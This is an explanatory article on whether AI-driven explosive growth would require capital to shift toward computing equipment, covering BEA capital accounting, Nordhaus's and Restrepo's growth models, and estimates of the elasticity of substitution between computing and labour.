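# Would AI-driven growth require a shift of capital toward computing equipment and semiconductors?

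## What the claim says and how capital is counted

In economics, capital means the produced things that organisations use year after year to make other things, such as buildings, machines, vehicles and software. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers, and some economists who study whether it could make economies grow many times faster than now argue that such growth would require computing equipment to become a much larger share of capital. If they are right, official statistics on capital might give an early sign that very fast growth was coming, and a lack of change in those statistics would be a reason to doubt it.

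Stanford Digital Economy Lab makes the argument most directly in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a web page that follows twelve US economic series. It says explosive growth from AI "will necessitate a shift toward information capital", meaning semiconductors and other computing equipment. The page is part of a wider set of AI indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched on 10 June 2026. The idea goes back to *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus built a growth model where fast-improving computers take over more and more of production. He listed a rising share of information capital among the signs to look for, and the Stanford group took this sign from the journal version he published in 2021.

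### Explosive growth and an ordinary boom

Nordhaus defines "explosive" growth as more than 20% a year. The Stanford group sets no threshold, but describes a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. Its main example is an economy where the need for human labour no longer limits output.

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles its output in about 35 years. At 3% the doubling takes about 23 years, and at 20% it takes less than four. After a decade, the 2% economy is 22% larger than at the start, the 3% economy is 34% larger, and the 20% economy is about six times as large.

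The Stanford claim is about growth of around 20%, not a one-point rise. A one-point rise would still be large, adding a tenth to output within ten years, and many people who are optimistic about AI expect no more than that. But an economy could gain that point from better software on its existing machines, or from firms learning to use them well, without much change in the makeup of its capital. So a modest acceleration would not count against the claim if capital didn't shift toward computers, and would do little to support it if capital did.

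### Necessary, usual or sufficient

If explosive growth "necessitates" a shift in the capital mix, it cannot happen without one, so a single clear case of explosive growth without the shift would disprove the claim. Nobody can look for such a case directly, because no large economy has ever sustained growth near 20% a year. The argument for necessity has to rest on theory and on episodes of slower growth.

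Even this strong version doesn't specify the size or timing of the shift. Without a stated size, it is hard to show that the shift hasn't happened, because even half a percentage point would count. The shift could also be necessary for fast growth but happen at the same time as the growth. Using the share as an early sign therefore requires a further premise, that computing equipment accumulates before output takes off. That premise is plausible enough, since firms have to install machines before they can use them.

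Elsewhere on the same page, the group more cautiously says it "seems probable" that throughout the transition capital, especially IT capital, would make up "an increasing cost share of the inputs to both research and production". On this reading, the shift usually accompanies explosive growth, so a rising share is evidence for such growth but not proof of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the share rises for other reasons. If computing's share rises in most decades anyway, another rise is weak evidence.

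A rising computing share is not enough to show that explosive growth is coming. Firms buy computers because they expect profits, and they can be wrong, or right about profits that never add up to a transformation. The June 2026 text of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes its indicators as consistent with a takeoff but "not necessarily proof of impending explosive economic growth". Readers of a chart may still take a rising share as proof, particularly when the tracker labels some of its readings "strong evidence". This is the easiest version of the claim to refute, because a single past boom in computer purchases followed by ordinary growth would be enough. Such a boom would not refute the separate claim that explosive growth requires a rising share.

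"Information capital" also changes its meaning along the way. In the sentence with "necessitate" it is hardware. In the "seems probable" sentence it includes software. When the group turns to data it uses three separate shares, and its confidence drops from one to the next:

- Information processing equipment as a share of all private nonresidential equipment. Explosive growth "will necessitate" a shift here.
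- Software as a share of software plus research and development (R&D). Explosive growth "will increase" the importance of software.
- Software and R&D together as a share of all private nonresidential fixed assets. Explosive growth "could increase" the importance of intellectual property.

Only the hardware share matches the strong claim, so most of the argument turns on that one.

### From a year's spending to a stock

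The data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles the US national accounts. *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the BEA's handbook, defines investment as spending on fixed assets, which are things that are produced and then used in production for more than a year. This includes replacements as well as additions, so a company that replaces all its servers every five years can invest heavily without increasing its stock of servers.

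The fleet grows in a given year only if investment exceeds the capital used up during that year, which most people call depreciation and BEA calls consumption of fixed capital. Total investment is called gross investment, and subtracting depreciation from it gives net investment.

The capital stock is what remains in use from past investment. The Stanford group uses the current-cost net stock, which subtracts depreciation and values what is left at today's prices. For example, if a server cost $10,000 a year ago and has lost a quarter of its value to wear and obsolescence, it would be worth $7,500 at last year's prices. If the price of an equivalent new server has also fallen by 20%, the old one enters the current-cost stock at $6,000, 40% less than it cost. Valuing old computers at their original prices would overstate the economy's capital stock, because nobody would pay those prices today.

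Adding up decades of purchases this way requires a price index for each kind of asset. Nordhaus thought shares in current dollars were "largely immune" to errors in measured prices. That is plainly true of investment, because a share of spending needs no index, but it is less true of the capital stock. The bureau, as Nordhaus describes its method, estimates the stock in constant prices and then converts it to current prices. If the index overstates how fast computers get cheaper, this method undervalues the older machines still in use. The error is limited because computers have short lives, so few ten-year-old servers remain in the stock.

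By this measure, American businesses and nonprofit organisations held $9.28 trillion of equipment at the end of 2024, according to BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). This total is the denominator of the hardware share, so one percentage point of the share is about $93 billion.

A few boundary rules affect what such a total includes. A laptop counts as investment if an accountant's office buys it but as consumption if a family does. Government purchases have their own accounts. Equipment counts in the country where it is installed, so the US stock includes a Taiwanese-made server running in Virginia but not one that an American company installs in Ireland. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that, on most estimates, roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. American figures therefore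 cover about half of the hardware that the claim concerns.

### Where computers, chips and data centres sit in the accounts

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, the BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) write that they do not regard AI as a type of asset in itself, although developing and applying it creates assets of several types. In June 2026 the bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. The regular accounts sort assets by what they are, and an AI data centre includes assets from all three main groups: structures, equipment and intellectual property products.

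The table shows where each item is counted and how, other things equal, more spending on it would affect information processing equipment's share of all equipment.

| Item | Place in the US accounts | Effect on the hardware share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, with the chips inside them | Information processing equipment (computers and peripherals) | Raises it |
| Networking gear | Information processing equipment (communications) | Raises it |
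| Hospital scanners, laboratory instruments, photocopiers | Information processing equipment (instruments and office machines) | Raises it |
| Chip-making machines | Industrial equipment (special industry machinery) | Lowers it |
| Turbines and transformers | Industrial equipment | Lowers it |
| Data-centre buildings, chip-factory buildings, power lines | Structures | None |
| Software, including AI applications | Intellectual property | None |
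| Research on algorithms and chip design | Intellectual property | None |
| Spare chips for repairs | Running cost, outside capital | None |

The Stanford group names semiconductors first, but BEA treats them wholly as intermediate goods, meaning parts that go into other products. Carpinelli and colleagues describe how an AI chip goes onto a board, which goes into a server and then a rack. The chip's price enters the investment figures only when somebody buys the finished machine. For AI, the figures still capture most of what one would want to measure, because chips are the most costly item in the data center.

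The accounts class chip-making machines as industrial equipment, in the same branch as food-processing and textile machinery. If the United States installed $93 billion of new chip-making machines, the denominator of the hardware share would rise by 1% and the numerator would not change, so the share would fall. An economy that was building the capacity to make far more computers would therefore appear, for a while, to be shifting capital away from them. In practice, most chip factories are in Asia, so most of this equipment never enters the American figures.

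The hardware share compares equipment only with other equipment, so it excludes buildings, along with any wiring and plumbing that are an integral part of them. This matters less than it might seem, because most of the value in a data centre is not in the structure, as the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They find the computer category harder to deal with, because it combines AI servers with ordinary office machines and the published accounts don't separate them.

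The wider category, information processing equipment, is an even looser measure. American firms invested $626.6 billion in it in 2025, according to BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026). Computers and peripherals made up $270.8 billion of that, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment* (2026). The remaining $356 billion or so, more than half the total, went on telephone and network equipment, medical devices, measuring instruments and similar equipment. Some of this serves data centres, but hospitals and laboratories would have bought a lot of it even without AI.

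Software investment is large enough that counting it changes the measured mix of capital. Carpinelli and colleagues put it at roughly three times investment in computer hardware in 2025. Whether software counts as capital or a running cost depends on the contract, which Highfill and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical transactions. A telephone company that pays $100 for a custom AI customer-service program has made a $100 investment in software. If its own staff develop the program, the accounts also record an investment, partly in R&D and partly in software. But a firm that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool has bought an intermediate input, which does not add to its capital, however useful the tool may be.

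When a company builds software for its own use, BEA values it at the cost of production, which since the 2018 revision has included a return on the equipment used to make it. The yearly services of a company's servers can therefore become part of the recorded value of the software they helped produce. This rule is defensible, but it means that a combined measure of hardware and software can grow faster than one would expect from either the machines or the programmers' pay, and that two studies of "information capital" may measure different things.

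### Three shares from the same machines

Even if everyone agreed on what a computer is, they could still measure computers' share of capital in three ways.

The investment share is spending on computers divided by all investment, or by GDP. DBnomics' *Table 1.5.5. Gross Domestic Product, Expanded Detail* (2026), a copy of the official table, lists private fixed investment for 2025, including housing, as $5,446.5 billion. Information processing equipment made up about 11.5% of this total, and computers and peripherals alone about 5%.

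The stock share is the value of the computers in use divided by the value of some wider stock, such as all equipment or all private capital. There is a simple link between this and spending. Each year the stock gains whatever firms invest and loses value through depreciation and falling prices. If it is to grow at a steady rate, investment has to cover those losses and supply the growth as well, which gives

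steady stock = investment ÷ (growth + depreciation + price decline)

The denominator of that fraction is large for computers and small for buildings. Spending a dollar a year on computers therefore supports a stock worth a couple of dollars, while spending the same amount on buildings supports a much larger stock.

The income share is the part of income that computers earn for their owners. The accounts record how much employees receive and how much is left over for the owners of firms, but no line shows what the servers earned as opposed to the office block. Economists fill the gap with the user cost, which is what a year's use of an asset costs, or roughly the rent that a leasing company would have to charge to break even. The owner wants a return on the money tied up in the asset and has to recover whatever value the asset loses during the year:

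yearly income = stock × (required return + depreciation + price decline)

A calculation from user cost assumes that owners earn the required return and no more. When chips are scarce, those who already own them may earn much more, and the calculation will then understate the income from computers.

In an example with invented rates, firms spend $50 billion this year on computers and $50 billion on buildings. Both kinds of spending grow by 5% a year in money terms, and investors require a 7% return on either asset. Computers lose 40% of their value a year from depreciation and falling prices combined. Buildings lose 3% from depreciation but gain 2% in price, for a net loss of 1%.

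The stock of computers settles at 50 ÷ 0.45, or $111 billion, and the stock of buildings at 50 ÷ 0.06, or $833 billion. To break even on $100 worth of computers, an owner has to take in $47 a year, with $7 for the return and $40 to cover their loss in value. Breaking even on $100 worth of buildings takes only $8 a year.

| | Computers | Buildings | Computers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment this year | $50bn | $50bn | 50% |
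| Net stock | $111bn | $833bn | 12% |
| Yearly user cost per $100 of stock | $47 | $8 | – |
| Yearly capital income | $52bn | $67bn | 44% |

Computers in this economy can correctly be counted as half of capital, an eighth of it, or slightly under half, depending on the measure. The stock alone understates their importance, because they make up an eighth of it but earn nearly half of all capital income.

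The theory behind the claim relies on the income share. Nordhaus explains that in a competitive economy, capital's share of national income equals the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. The same is true of a single kind of capital. If capital as a whole received 40% of national income in the example, computers would receive about 18%, and 10% more computers would add about 1.8% to output. The stock share doesn't measure this effect. The Stanford group's more cautious sentence refers to a "cost share", which is an income share, but all three of its information-capital series measure stocks. This choice is understandable because BEA publishes stocks, and using them doesn't require estimating a required return. However, it means the chart doesn't directly measure the share that the argument predicts will change.

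Investment is often the better stand-in. Dividing the income formula by the stock formula gives the ratio of an asset's yearly income to the yearly spending on it:

income ÷ investment = (required return + value loss) ÷ (growth + value loss)

For computers in the example, this ratio is 47 ÷ 45, so income and spending almost match. For buildings it is 8 ÷ 6. If the required return equaled the growth rate, the ratio would be one for both assets, and each asset's investment share would equal its income share. The income share is also not very sensitive to errors in the assumed depreciation rate. If computers lose 30% of their value a year instead of 40%, their share of the stock rises from 12% to 15%, but their share of capital income stays at 44%. These calculations assume an economy in a steady state, so they do not describe a sudden boom.

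If firms raise the share of investment that goes into computers to 60%, the income share rises in the long run by ten points, to 54%, and the stock share by only five, to 17%. Relative to trend, the stock of computers covers half the distance to its new level in about a year and a half, while the stock of buildings takes nearly twelve years. A burst of computer buying therefore appears in the stock figures soon after it starts and disappears from them almost as soon after it stops.

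Faster growth in spending raises computers' share of the capital stock even if firms don't shift their spending toward computers, which bears on the word "necessitate". If spending is again split equally between computers and buildings but grows by 25% a year instead of 5%, the stock of computers is 50 ÷ 0.65, the stock of buildings is 50 ÷ 0.26, and computers make up 29% of the total, up from 12%. Long-lived assets normally make up much of the stock because decades of old purchases are still in use, but when spending grows this fast, the old purchases are small relative to the new ones. Almost any kind of explosive growth would therefore raise the stock share of short-lived equipment somewhat, whether or not computers caused the growth. The Stanford group's hardware share should show less of this effect than the example does, because it leaves buildings out of the denominator, and the trucks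 and machine tools that remain wear out much sooner than buildings.

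## The growth model behind the claim

The link between explosive growth and computers' share of income comes from a small growth model by Nordhaus. He started with the standard components economists use to explain why growth settles to a steady rate, then changed the assumption about which input improves. With that change, and one condition on how easily computers can replace labour, growth in the model never settles.

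### Output, saving and growth

Firms in the model make a single product, which people either consume or turn into new capital. The inputs are labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital, which covers computers and software without separating them. Information capital gets better every year, so it enters production as effective capital, the number of machines (K) times an index of their quality (A).

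output = F(A × K, labour)

A firm that keeps the same number of machines while each one improves by 10% has 10% more effective capital. People save a constant fraction of output, all of the saving goes into new machines, and some of the old machines wear out:

yearly change in K = saving rate × output − depreciation rate × K

The growth of output is then the growth of each input, weighted by the share of income that the input earns. With S for information capital's income share,

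growth of output = S × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − S) × growth of labour

Income shares serve as the weights because, under competition, they measure how strongly output responds to each input. If computers account for 4% of income and effective computing grows by 20% a year, they add 0.8 points to growth. If they accounted for 40%, the same improvement would add 8 points. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Because computers' share of income was small, this did not have much effect on the growth of the whole economy.

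The equation also gives a size for the shift, which the Stanford group's claim lacks. Suppose labour is constant and the number of machines grows in step with output. The equation then reduces to

growth of output = yearly improvement in quality × S ÷ (1 − S)

Growth of 20% a year requires an income share of two thirds if quality improves by 10% a year, or 40% if quality improves by 30% a year. With a share of 4% and a 10% improvement, the economy grows by about 0.4% a year.

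In the model, explosive growth requires a large computing share. But this result depends on the assumption that all technical progress takes place inside information capital. If AI also helped firms find better ways to use everything else, output could grow faster without any change in S.

### Substitution below, at and above one

Whether S rises as computers improve depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour. If effective computing doubles relative to labour, each unit of computing becomes less scarce and so earns less compared with an hour of work. The elasticity determines how much less, and therefore whether computing's total income rises or falls relative to labour's.

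| Elasticity | Earnings per unit of computing, relative to wages | Total earnings of computing, relative to labour's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −58% | −16% |
| 1 | −50% | No change |
| 1.25 | −43% | +15% |
| 2 | −29% | +41% |

With an elasticity below one, firms can't do much with extra computing unless they also have more people. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs nurses, even if the software gets cheaper. Computing's share of income shrinks toward zero no matter how fast computers improve, and output eventually grows no faster than the labour force, so output per person stops growing.

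When the elasticity is exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), the lower earnings per unit exactly offset the larger quantity, so the share stays constant and growth settles at the steady rate in the formula above. Faster improvement in computers would raise that rate once, but growth would not keep accelerating.

Above one, computing's share climbs toward 100%. Labour is now useful but no longer essential, because enough machines could produce the output alone. Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft: output per pilot doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when a drone needs none. As labour's share vanishes, output becomes proportional to effective capital, and the growth equation turns into

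growth of output = improvement in quality + saving rate × (output ÷ K) − depreciation rate

The middle term causes the acceleration. Output per machine rises every year because the machines get better, and a constant fraction of that output buys new machines, so the number of machines grows faster every year. If the saving rate is 20%, quality improves by 10% a year, depreciation is 10%, and a year's output initially equals the value of the stock of machines, output grows by 20% in the first year. Seven years later each machine produces about twice as much and growth is 40%, and after another seven years it is about 80%. The machines in this model don't need workers, so they avoid the diminishing returns of an ordinary growth model, where extra machines add less and less because there are too few workers to operate them.

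The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this process even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Growth speeds up because the innovation reaches a growing share of the economy.

Nordhaus also writes that the return on capital would fall to zero as growth accelerated, which seems inconsistent with his own equation. Each machine produces 10% more every year and takes the same amount of output to build, so the return should rise. A rising return also makes the model's constant saving rate easier to defend than a return of zero would.

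### The simulation

Nordhaus ran the model with numbers to check that the runaway result was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth ran away after about 70 years. It crossed his 20% line at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%. At that point, the growth equation requires 80% of (10% + growth of K) to equal 20%, so the number of machines is growing by 15% a year on top of the improvement in each one.

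By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though labour's share of income is close to zero. With labour constant and all the progress in capital, wages in this kind of model grow at output's growth rate divided by the elasticity, which here means four fifths as fast as output. Workers get richer very quickly, though their income grows more slowly than that of the owners of machines.

The date of the runaway is much less robust than the pattern. Nordhaus notes that slower capital growth would greatly delay it. The elasticity of 1.25 is also an assumption, and published estimates range from below one to above one.

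### When consumers do the shifting

Households can also substitute one good for another. Nordhaus models an economy that makes two goods, which he calls information and handicrafts, from the same input. Productivity rises quickly in information and slowly or not at all in handicrafts, so information gets steadily cheaper. Total consumption grows at the average of the two sectors' productivity growth rates, weighted by what consumers spend on each.

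If consumers respond weakly to prices, with an elasticity below one, they eventually spend most of their money on handicrafts, and overall growth falls toward the rate in that stagnant sector. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using the performing arts as an example. If the elasticity is above one, spending moves toward information, and overall growth rises toward the rate in that sector. Nordhaus calls this second case "growth euphoria".

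If productivity in the information sector rises by 10% a year, substitution in consumption can bring consumption growth close to 10% but never above it, because producing more information does not create more of the input people use to produce it. Substitution in production has no such limit, because machines add to the output that pays for more machines. In the 2015 version of the paper, Nordhaus wrote that a singularity could arise from either consumption or production, but his 2017 revision attributes unbounded growth only to substitution in production.

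The two-good economy also has no capital. It supports a claim about computing equipment only if making information goods requires more of that equipment than making other goods, which is likely for cloud services but less obvious for phone calls.

### How quickly the share can rise

The two-good model yields a simple rule, which works for firms choosing inputs as well as for consumers choosing goods:

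yearly growth of (computing's share ÷ share of everything else) = (elasticity − 1) × yearly fall in computing's relative price

If the price falls by 10% and the elasticity is 1.25, buyers increase the relative quantity by about 12.5%. They pay 10% less for each unit, so relative spending rises by about 2.5%. This is a 2.5% increase in the spending ratio, not a 2.5-percentage-point increase in the spending share.

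Nordhaus applies the rule to information processing equipment. He puts its share at about 2.0% in 2000, and its relative price then fell by about 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, the rule gives a share of 2.6% after a decade, close to the actual share. Matching a single observation with one chosen elasticity is weak evidence for that value, but it does indicate the rough size of the shift. He calculates that the same shift raised consumption growth from 1.20% to 1.26% a year.

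Suppose computing earns 4% of all income and has to reach 80%, the share at which growth took off in the simulation. The ratio of its income to all other income has to rise from 4:96 to 80:20, a 96-fold increase. The time this takes is very sensitive to the two inputs to the rule.

| Elasticity | Price falls 10% a year | Price falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never (share shrinks) | Never (share shrinks faster) |
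| 1 | Never (share constant) | Never (share constant) |
| 1.25 | About 180 years | About 60 years |
| 2 | About 45 years | About 15 years |

In the slowest of the rising cases, computing's share grows from 4% to 5% in the first ten years, a change that an ordinary investment cycle could easily produce or hide. In the fastest, it reaches about 46% in the same period. Someone who thinks the elasticity is 2 should therefore expect very different data from someone who thinks it is 1.25, well before either of them expects explosive growth.

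The rule gives 180 years and the simulation gives 70, although both use the same elasticity and the same 10%. Part of the difference arises because the rule assumes that computing's price relative to wages falls steadily, whereas in the simulation it ends up falling faster as growth in the stock of machines accelerates. The starting point accounts for more of the difference. When the same equations start from a 4% share, the runaway takes well over a century. The 70 years therefore only make sense for an economy where information capital already earns a substantial part of income, and computers alone earn far less than that today.

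### An economy limited by computing power

A newer model leads to a similar conclusion without assuming any particular elasticity. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run to an economy that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

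He starts from a list of all the kinds of work that output requires. People or computers can do each kind, and the amount done is

work done = human labour + computing power ÷ α

where α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour at that kind of work. For work that computers cannot do at all, α is infinite. Restrepo then makes two main assumptions. By some date α becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of AGI in symbols. And the total amount of computing power, or compute, grows without limit.

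The first assumption is weaker than it sounds, because α can be enormous. Matching one good therapist might take a whole data centre, in which case automating the work wouldn't be worthwhile. The assumption also covers physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. Where necessary, Restrepo reinterprets compute as a bundle of computing resources and energy. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Compute and human skill are the only inputs, so the model leaves out land, buildings and vehicles.

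Some of the work is a bottleneck, meaning that as output grows without limit, either the quantity of that work or the value of an extra unit of it must also grow without limit. Restrepo suggests food, shelter, energy and science as likely bottlenecks. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. His candidates include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

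Computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose they didn't, and left one kind entirely to humans. As compute grew, the economy would have ever more of everything else and a fixed amount of this one thing, whose value would climb until it paid to move some compute across. Once that has happened everywhere, a worker is worth exactly the compute that he or she saves. Output becomes a sum:

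output = constant × (compute + compute equivalent of human labour)

plus a limited contribution from people in supplementary work.

For example, suppose one unit of compute can replace one worker, and the economy has 100 workers. With 100 units of compute, compute accounts for half of all income. With 900 units, it accounts for 90%, and doubling those 900 units to 1,800 raises output by 90%. As compute grows further, output's growth rate approaches that of compute, and compute's share of income approaches 100%. Unlike in Nordhaus's simulation, wages level off, because no employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the computers that could do the same job.

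Substitution enters this model through the definition of AGI, under which computers can replace people within every kind of work. Restrepo's result therefore holds even if different kinds of work, such as nursing and diagnosis, are very poor substitutes for each other. Someone who thinks past data show an elasticity of substitution below one could consistently accept the result, on the view that earlier computers could do only some kinds of work.

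His figures allow a rough estimate of the timing. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now, based on an estimate for 2023, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore still have thousands to millions of times the capacity of all computers. For compute to make up 80% of the combined total, it would have to double another 15 to 25 times. At the pace of 2007 to 2023, when it doubled about every 1.6 years, that would take 24 to 40 years. The calculation assumes that a computer needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, and nobody knows whether that is right even to within a factor of a thousand.

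The same figures imply that capacity grew by about 29% a year up to 2007 and 54% a year afterwards. If output in the AGI economy grew at the same rate as compute, and compute continued to grow at either rate, output growth would be well above 20% a year. When AI also does the research, output grows faster still, by a factor that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Restrepo doesn't find runaway growth, because that would require the growth of compute to explode, and his model takes that growth as given.

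Taking it as given is the weakest part of the model for the present question. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, point out that much of the historical growth in compute came from cheaper and better chips, and that this improvement has slowed for ordinary processors. Performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If efficiency stopped improving, spending would have to grow as fast as compute, and the economy would have to produce the output to pay for it.

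Nordhaus includes that loop. Restrepo's end state and the last stage of Nordhaus's model have almost the same form, with output proportional to computing power. Nordhaus then lets people invest output in more machines, and growth accelerates as long as the machines keep improving. If they stop improving, the growth rate in his equation becomes constant, at a level that depends on how much output a machine yields and how much of that output people reinvest. Choosing between the two papers on whether AGI would bring a growth explosion therefore requires knowing how fast an economy full of computers could build more of them.

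Restrepo's account of the transition also bears on whether computing's share of the capital stock would rise early enough to serve as a warning. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, computers take over work gradually as the stock of compute grows, and wages and output change smoothly. If automation is instead held back by a lack of better algorithms, compute can be plentiful but have modest effects until a new method arrives and the value of compute jumps. In that second case, the share would give a long warning, but an observer beforehand would see a lot of hardware and little growth, as in a failed boom.

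### What the argument has to assume

Both models behind the claim assume that computers can easily replace labour. Nordhaus assumes an elasticity of substitution above one, and Restrepo assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost. Restrepo's assumption is stronger than necessary. Thompson and colleagues show that AI only needs to do enough tasks to keep output growing, provided that the remaining tasks are not essential. For instance, they doubt that computers could replace athletes, since people watch sport to see humans struggle, but an economy can grow without more athletes. If computers could not do some essential task, though, growth in either model would fall back to the rate at which output of that task grows.

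The capital also has to be something that firms can produce without limit. Nordhaus assumes that machines are built from output alone and that minerals, sites and power never run short. He defends this with the history of computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, while a desktop machine of the 2010s drew 75 watts and did vastly more, so the energy needed for one operation fell by a factor of about ten trillion. But these gains in computing aren't evidence that similar savings are possible in smelting steel or heating a house. Thompson and colleagues raise a similar objection to Restrepo, who assumes constant returns to labour and compute alone. They consider this a strong assumption if scarce materials still limit production, and argue that his results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers.

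Finally, computing has to be the capital that matters. This is an assumption of the models, so they provide no evidence for it. Nordhaus writes that he will "sweep all other inputs into labor". Offices, lorries, machine tools and power stations therefore grow at the rate of the labour force, however rich the economy becomes, and receive none of its saving. Information capital is the only capital anyone can accumulate, so it makes up 100% of the capital stock throughout. In his simulation, its share of total income rises, while the share going to labour and the inputs he counts as labour falls. The equations and the chart would have been identical if he had labelled the improving input "robots" or "factories".

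Restrepo's category of compute is also broad once it includes the energy used for physical work. An economy could satisfy his equations, with nearly all income going to compute, even if power stations made up a large part of its capital.

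## Whether cheaper computing raises or lowers its share of income

In Nordhaus's model, cheaper computing raises computing's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is above one. Economists have estimated this elasticity in several ways, with some results above one and others below.

The estimates most relevant to this question come from *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, April 2026), a preliminary draft. The paper separates information capital (computers, communications equipment and software) from other capital.

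### Elasticities from changes in cost shares

Nobody can observe an elasticity directly, so the authors infer it from how each input's share of firms' costs changes when prices change. In words, their equation is

change in an input's cost share = drift + sum of (coefficient × change in each input's price relative to wages)

The drift covers changes in technology that make firms use more or less of an input at any given price.

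The data cover nine industries, including manufacturing, retail, transport and finance, in the United States and eleven European countries. Bontadini and colleagues averaged the data over 1998–2007 and over 2011–2019, so each industry in each country has at most two observations, for a total of 216. They dropped mining, energy supply and construction, where land is an important input that the data omit. They also dropped the information and communication industry, because substitution may work differently among software producers.

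The first estimates use two inputs at a time. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.54 between all capital and labour, 0.82 between information capital and everything else, and 0.39 between software alone and everything else. The draft gives no standard errors for these figures, which matters most for the 0.82 because it is not far below one.

With more than two inputs, a single elasticity can't describe how firms respond to a price change. If computers get cheaper, a firm may also change how much research it does and how many vehicles it runs. The paper therefore uses the Morishima elasticity, which measures how much the ratio between two inputs changes when the price of one changes by 1% and all other prices stay the same. If this elasticity is below one, the input that gets cheaper loses cost share relative to the other. Its value depends on which of the two prices changes.

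They estimated the elasticity of substitution among information capital, other physical capital, other intangible capital (such as research and investment in how a firm is organised) and labour. The twelve estimates are all below one, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. When the price of information capital changes, the elasticity is 0.59 relative to labour, 0.61 relative to other physical capital and 0.65 relative to other intangibles. If information capital gets 10% cheaper, firms use about 5.8% more of it and 0.2% less labour. The extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price, so spending on information capital falls by about 4% relative to wages.

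If these figures also hold for AI, cheaper computing will shrink computing's share of income. The paper compares this to farming, which became so productive that its share of the economy dwindled. In the paper's 40-year projection of cost shares, information capital gets 10% cheaper each year and its share falls to zero within 30 years, while labour's share rises. Labour's share rises further if information capital gets 20% cheaper each year and other intangibles get 10% cheaper.

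The direction of this projection is more believable than its endpoint. The equation subtracts a fixed number of percentage points each year, and once the share drops below about 1.6%, the coefficients imply that firms buy less computing when it gets cheaper. The projection also goes far beyond the data, since the measured price of information capital fell by only 0.6% a year on average in the second period.

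### Digital capital's income since 1987

Bontadini and colleagues also calculated digital capital's share of American nonfarm business income from 1987 to 2024. The share earned by software capital, which they define to include both finished software and software R&D, rose sharply from 2017. Much of the rise was in the software-producing industries, which make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy. In the rest of the economy, digital capital's share rose modestly, mostly because manufacturers and research firms did more software R&D.

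The rise does not contradict the low elasticities, because it happened largely in an industry that the estimates leave out and mostly after the estimation period ended in 2019. It has also coincided with ordinary growth so far. A companion paper, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), attributes half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software R&D, but that growth averaged 2% a year.

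Part of the gap between software producers and everyone else comes from how the accounts treat rented computing. When a retailer rents computing from a cloud provider, the accounts record the payment as the retailer's running cost. The servers count as the provider's capital, and their earnings as its capital income. Suppose the retailer pays $10 million in wages, earns $1 million from its own computers and rents another $1 million worth of computing. Its recorded computing income is 10% of its wage bill, although it uses computing worth 20%.

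Bontadini and colleagues correct for this by adding the rental payments to the capital income of the industries that use the computing. Digital capital's share outside the software industries then rises noticeably more, and the gap narrows. The correction is rough, because they took their cloud spending figures from a market research firm and couldn't separate AI from ordinary computing.

The correction changes computing's share of national income little, because the accounts already included the income from rented computing under the provider's name. Renting does affect the elasticities, because the paper estimated them from the industries that rent, without the correction. As those industries moved to the cloud, their recorded computing grew more slowly than their actual use, which pushes the estimates down. The paper acknowledges this bias but does not give its size. Correcting it could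 plausibly lift the 0.82 above one. The 0.39 for software would need a much larger correction to exceed one, and cloud computing barely existed in the first of the two periods.

### Studies that find strong substitution

The best-known estimate above one comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who in 2014 compared countries' labour shares with the prices of their investment goods. Labour's share fell most where investment goods had become much cheaper, and they inferred an elasticity of substitution of about 1.2 between labour and capital as a whole. But Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates for total capital are well below one, and that as capital accumulated, returns have historically fallen fast enough to stop capital's share of income from exploding.

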